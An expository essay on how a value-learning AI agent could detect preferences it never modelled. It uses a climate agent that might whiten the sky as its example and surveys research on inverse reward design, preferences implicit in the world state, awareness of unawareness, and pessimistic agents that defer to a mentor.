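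Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that w is −2 and 0.8 that it is 0. Each vote is equally probable under both hypotheses, so after a million votes the agent still gives −2 a probability of 0.2. Then someone proposes the reflective particles. The new plan's advantage is 1 + w, which the agent expects to be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so it recommends the plan. If its prior had given −2 a probability of 0.6, which fits the votes equally well, the expected advantage would have been −0.2 and it would have recommended B.

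Votes about other things can help if the prior links them to the sky. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that residents care about scenery. It gives a probability of 0.8 that they would mind a white sky if they do care, and 0.3 if they don't, which averages to 0.55. Votes on tree-lined streets then raise the probability that they care about scenery to 0.9, which raises the probability that they would mind a white sky to 0.75. More votes on streets could raise it to 0.8 but no higher, because those votes don't test the assumed link between scenery and the sky.

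### What people write and say

The agent can treat writing as evidence, as it does votes, by asking how probable the writing would be under each weight. If people who would mind a white sky are three times as likely to write fondly about blue ones as those who wouldn't, a single fond remark raises the probability of a dislike from 0.2 to 0.43. A thousand remarks provide much less than a thousand times as much evidence, since people repeat each other's phrases.

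The sky changes from day to day, which gives people a reason to mention it. They have much less reason to write that they enjoy having oxygen in the air. Text also shows the direction of a preference more easily than its strength. Someone who writes "what a lovely blue sky" might give up two units of cooling to keep it blue, or almost none. The agent could compare how people write about parks and traffic noise with how they vote on them, then use that relationship to estimate how much they value a blue sky. The estimate could be wrong, because people may write a lot about things they would give up easily.

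The agent can also ask people directly, though their judgments may be more reliable than the reasons they give. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned an act in a story and then justified their judgment by citing harms that the story had ruled out. If a resident still objects to the white sky because of her lungs after learning that the particles are harmless, her objection may be real even though her stated reason is mistaken.

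### Inference from other values

People can often predict what a stranger wants without having seen any relevant behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he has never had the chance to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone could guess that he doesn't want one there. A scorpion threatens his health, and he presumably values his health. He argues that an agent could likewise infer values from other values, and gives this formula for the value of an outcome o:

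V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

r(o) is the value that a person gives the outcome for its own sake. The sum runs over the other outcomes x that o makes more or less likely, and Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. If having the flu is 10 units worse for her than not having it, and the vaccine lowers her chance of catching it from 0.4 to 0.1, being vaccinated is worth 3 units to her. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method might infer that she enjoys being vaccinated, and would then have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid the flu.

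Sotala makes a similar complaint about utility functions, which record what people prefer but not why. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this unworkable, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. An agent that knew only that landowners preferred unlimited ownership could not have inferred that a limited height would serve them nearly as well.

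De Font-Reaulx argues that unprecedented catastrophes should be easy for such an agent to recognise, because they would destroy so much that people already value. This seems right for the catalyst in Russell's example that consumes a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen, but it works less well for the sky. Suppose a white sky raises the chance of a bad tourist season from 0.2 to 0.3, and a bad season lowers value by 4 units. The agent infers a value of −0.4 for the white sky and scores the particle plan at +0.6. If residents also dislike the colour for its own sake, with r at −2, the plan is really worth −1.4. The formula includes that dislike as r, but the agent can't calculate r from the consequences of a white sky.

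An agent might do better if the dislike follows from a more general taste. Residents who object to pylons and billboards may like natural-looking surroundings, in which case they would probably object to an artificial white sky. But the same objections could come from a taste for uncluttered views, which a plain white sky would satisfy. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and no experiments, so we don't know how often an agent would choose the right generalisation.

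### The state in which people have kept the world

People also leave evidence in their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, return to the robot that would break a vase on its way to a purple door. Alice lived in the room before the robot arrived, and the vase is still whole. If she didn't care about the vase and half of her convenient routes went through it, the chance of it surviving ten crossings would be about one in a thousand, whereas we would expect it to survive if she did care.

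Their method considers every past that could have led to the present state, s₀, and adds up the probabilities:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

θ is a list of weights, and the noisy-choice model gives the probability of Alice's actions under those weights. The method then looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, taking account of a prior. It successfully avoided the vase, and in another test it inferred from a basket of apples that Alice wanted apples picked. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet, from which a robot can infer that people have avoided walking on it.

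These first tests used small grids, for which the researchers supplied the attributes and the rules by which the world changed. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) later replaced these with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

The method doesn't work when people could not have changed the attribute. Shah and colleagues moved the vase to a place that Alice would never have passed on the way to her goal. The method gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which the vase was in her way, and it avoided the vase. Uncertainty about the starting point would not help with the sky, since for nearly all of history nobody could have whitened it from any starting point. Shah and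 colleagues say the same of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere but did not put there.

The evidence may improve once people can whiten the sky and don't. If an indifferent population would have whitened it by now with a probability of 0.1, finding it still blue multiplies the odds that people care about its color by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Even that small increase is too large if people held back because of the expense.

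### Reactions to a picture

The agent can create the missing variation by showing residents two pictures of their town that differ only in the sky, so residents don't have to name what they dislike. If w is −2, they will prefer the one with the blue sky 88 per cent of the time, and if w is 0, half the time. About nine answers on average are enough for odds of 20 to 1, whereas a million votes on the old plans gave no evidence.

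A picture can't show what living under a white sky for thirty years would be like. Sotala suggests that an unsure agent could model how rewarding a person would find life in the proposed circumstances, and so predict how she would come to value them. He cites research suggesting that emotions depend on how people appraise a situation, so anything that seems like a loss can cause sadness, even a loss nobody has experienced before. A model of these appraisals might therefore predict reactions to a new kind of sky.

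The prediction may depend on how long after the change the agent considers. Residents could be miserable in the first month and hardly notice the sky after ten years, while their children might find pictures of blue skies garish. An agent that counted only the later reactions could justify almost any change that people get used to. For the more extreme case of an agent that rewrites people's minds to make them happier, Sotala proposes that the agent first ask whether people would approve under their present values. The climate agent could likewise ask whether residents accept a plan that relies on their getting used to the result.

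### Preferences that nobody has formed

Most residents have never thought about a permanently white sky, so they may not have a preference for the agent to find. De Font-Reaulx would say that they do, because he defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it. On this view, the agent has to predict that judgment, and its prediction can be right or wrong before anyone considers the question.

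We could object that it would be odd to say someone who tries a new dish and enjoys it had liked it all along, since she has only just found out what it tastes like. People may also form different preferences depending on how they encounter something. Sotala thinks a person's values may have no single end point, because the order in which the person considers dilemmas can change their conclusions. If residents would reject the white sky if they first saw it in a painting, but accept it after a hot summer, the agent can't discover which answer they already held.

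Both views can be right about different preferences. If residents reach the same verdict however the agent introduces the subject, defining their preference as what they would judge works well. If their weights range from −3 to −1 depending on the introduction, they have a definite dislike but no exact weight. If the weights range from −2 to +2, they have no settled preference, and the agent would help create one by asking the question in a particular way.

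Sotala suggests that an agent might use this freedom to guide people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their present values allow it. This would be risky for the climate agent, because the easiest preference to satisfy is one that allows the plan it already prefers. It would be safer to keep the whole range of weights and accept a plan only if it does well across most of them.

### An agent with no variable for the sky

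The agent can't draw the right picture or notice the relevant sentences in a letter if its climate model has no variable for the light that reaches the ground. It first has to become aware that the sky can change colour.

Economists have studied how someone's beliefs should change when she discovers a possibility she had never imagined. In their earlier models, Karni and Vierø used a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If she had given two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and now gives a new one 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still in a ratio of 3 to 2. But the person in these models always believes she now knows every possibility, however often she has been surprised.

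*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) lets her expect surprises by adding a consequence called "none of the above". Suppose that plans A and B can each lead to "cooler" or "no cooler". A state of the world specifies what each plan would lead to, so there are four states. Adding "none of the above" raises the number to nine, five of which she can describe only in part. If she discovers the consequence "cooler under a white sky", there are sixteen states, and she can fully describe nine of them. After a discovery, she may think there is less left to discover, as people did when explorers filled in the map, or more, as they did after some discoveries in physics.

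She also gives the unknown a utility, low if she fears it and high if it excites her. A low utility makes her more cautious when she thinks an unknown consequence is likely. When she learns that the sky may turn white, she can consult her own feelings, but a value-learning agent still has to find out how residents feel.

#### Asking what else matters

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) presents an agent that asks an expert for both the new concept and its relevance. In the paper's barley farm example, the agent's model includes yield and protein, and the agent observes a numerical reward after each harvest. If two harvests have the same yield and protein but different rewards, no reward function over those two attributes can be right. The agent then asks the expert, in effect, "Other than yield and protein, what else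 do I care about?" The expert might answer "bad publicity". The agent adds bad publicity to its model and reward function, and learns what affects it from later harvests and further questions.

In simulations, the agent learned the best policy even when it started without knowing about factors critical to success. This is close to what Russell wanted from Robbie, but the setup makes the task easier in three ways. The agent observes its reward directly, while the climate agent has to infer people's utility from noisy votes. The expert knows the whole problem and always tells the truth. Once the agent has heard a new word, it can immediately observe what the word refers to.

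The agent also needs two conflicting rewards before it asks this question. If the sky has always been blue, no two rewards will conflict until a plan has turned it white. Until then, the agent keeps its model as simple as possible and assigns zero reward to any combination of attributes for which it has no evidence. This default is harmless for a barley crop, because the farmer can plant again next year, but it repeats the original mistake when the change to the sky is permanent.

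### A reserve of probability for something not listed

An agent can assign some probability to the hypothesis that people care about something it hasn't listed, but it then has to decide what choices that hypothesis predicts. A crude approach is to treat each choice as a coin toss.

This would have helped Robbie, who was sure that a paperclip was worth at least 25 cents. His best hypothesis gave each of Harriet's refusals a probability of 7.6 per cent, while a coin toss gives it 50 per cent, so each refusal multiplies the odds that something is missing from his list by about 6.6. If Robbie had set aside only 1 per cent for that possibility, three refusals would have raised its odds to nearly 3 to 1.

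The same rule makes the agent overconfident in the case of the sky. As long as no plan changes the sky, the known attributes predict votes better than a coin toss, and each vote divides the odds in favour of the reserve by about 1.12 on average. A reserve of 5 per cent falls to about 0.02 per cent after 50 votes. The agent would then be almost certain that its list was complete when someone first proposed whitening the sky.

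The mistake comes from using one reserve for two possibilities. The first is that an unlisted attribute has influenced past votes, and good predictions are evidence against this. The second is that people care about something no past plan has changed. Past votes are equally probable whether or not this is true, so the agent should hold a separate reserve for it and keep that reserve at its original size, however well it predicts those votes.

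The agent also can't tell from a reserve which plan to avoid. If A and B each have a 5 per cent chance of an unlisted effect that would lower its value by 50, the expected value of both falls by 2.5 and A is still better by 1. The agent needs some reason to think that A is more likely to have such an effect, for example that it puts something into the stratosphere that nobody has put there before.

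### Acting or asking

Suppose a plan gains 1 on the known attributes and has a 5 per cent chance of a side effect that harms people by 50. The agent can carry it out, do nothing, or lose 0.1 by asking people about it and go ahead only if they don't object. We assume for now that their answer is always right.

| Decision | If the side effect is harmless (95%) | If it costs 50 (5%) | Expected value |
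|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −49 | −1.5 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.85 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that assigns no probability to the side effect expects +1 from acting and 0.9 from asking, so it acts without asking. This choice is reasonable given its beliefs, since asking could only lose it 0.1.

If p is the probability of the harmful side effect, acting is worth 1 − 50p and asking is worth 0.9 − p. Asking is the best decision whenever p is between about 0.2 per cent and 90 per cent. The agent therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance of an unimagined harm is 2 per cent or 10, which nobody could say. But the reserve that shrank to 0.02 per cent is well below this range, so an agent using it would act without asking.

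People's answers don't have to be perfect either. If they are wrong 10 per cent of the time in each direction, asking is still worth 0.51. Whether people learn about the side effect at all matters more. An agent with no variable for the sky can't mention it, but it can give people the full engineering plan and let them, or other experts, work out what else the plan would change.

### Terrain that was absent from training

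The agent still needs a way to recognise which plans it should ask about. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose comparing each new situation with the ones the agent's designers had in mind. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will travel over dirt and grass to a target. She tests it on maps with only those kinds of terrain and forgets about lava, so the function has no penalty for lava. A robot that followed the function literally would drive through lava whenever that route was shorter.

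Their robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she probably wrote one that worked well on her training maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in training)

The average is over the behaviour that her written reward produces on the training maps, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Since those maps contain no lava, a weight of −10 on lava leads to the same behaviour there as 0 or +10. What she wrote is therefore equally consistent with all three weights, and the fact that she didn't mention lava is no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

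This uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises expected reward. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 2 units and the three weights are equally likely. The weights average zero, so the shortcut has an expected value of +2 and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise reward under the worst plausible weight, which makes the shortcut worth −8, so the robot goes around the lava.

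In a harder test, the robot had no category for lava, only 50 sensor readings whose values depended on the terrain. The readings from lava were unlike any in training, and the robot still avoided it. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot was still looking for a reward that was a weighted sum of the readings, but the classifier's categories were not a weighted sum of them. This made it harder to find rewards that matched the behaviour in training and to judge how uncertain to be about them. Similarly, a climate agent with light measurements for each plan could notice that one plan was unlike all the others, even if it had no concept of sky colour. It could not do this if it first reduced every plan to temperature and cost.

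Worst-case planning also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the weight on the sky may be anything from −2 to +2. If the agent measures whiteness, today's sky scores 0 and a white sky scores 1. Plan A then has a worst case of 1 − 2 = −1 and plan B is worth 0, so the agent chooses B. If it measures blueness, the white sky scores 0 and today's sky scores 1. Plan A is then worth 1 and plan B has a worst case of −2, so the agent chooses A. The researchers therefore compare rewards with a reference point. If that point is the starting state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is, though in their tests the average conditions from training gave the best results.

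These were small simulated maps, and the method works only if the robot's hypothesis space contains something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava if neither had appeared in training. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this. The robots that Merker and colleagues described in 2026 ask such questions but choose them from a list of known attributes.

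### Can a cautious agent do anything?

Every plan changes something that isn't on the list. A new flood wall, for example, changes the shadows on a street and the sound of the river. An agent that treated each such change as a possible disaster would never build the wall. If the particle plan affected a thousand unlisted quantities and the agent lost 0.1 units by asking about each, it would lose 100 units to gain 1.

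Penalising every change doesn't solve this. Shah and colleagues tested a robot that tried to keep everything as it had found it. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. When the train needed a new battery, the robot supplied one only if its instructions explicitly rewarded keeping the train running and the penalty for change was small. A climate agent with a strong enough penalty for change would oppose cooling the planet, even though that is the purpose of the plans.

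The agent can limit its questions to quantities that would move outside the range people have already experienced. Most of the thousand quantities will stay within that range, as the shadows on a street do, and past choices provide at least some evidence about those. A permanently white sky over the whole planet is far outside it. The agent can also ask about many quantities at once by showing a picture of the town that includes the sky, the shadows and the river.

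*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a very cautious agent can still become useful if it has a mentor, who may be a person. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95 per cent. If four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, it keeps the first three. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across the models it kept. A higher threshold makes it more pessimistic. When the mentor seems likely to do much better than the chosen policy's worst case, the agent lets the mentor decide.

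Under their assumptions, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to name the event, so the guarantee could cover a white sky that nobody had thought to mention. If a decision made within this system ever turned the sky white, the mentor would almost certainly have made it.

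The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run in general, and Cohen and Hutter can only hope that practical approximations will keep its properties. Like the barley agent, it also observes its rewards. Even in theory, it can be too cautious. If residents would be happy under a white sky, the agent will probably never give them the cheaper cooling unless the mentor tries it first.
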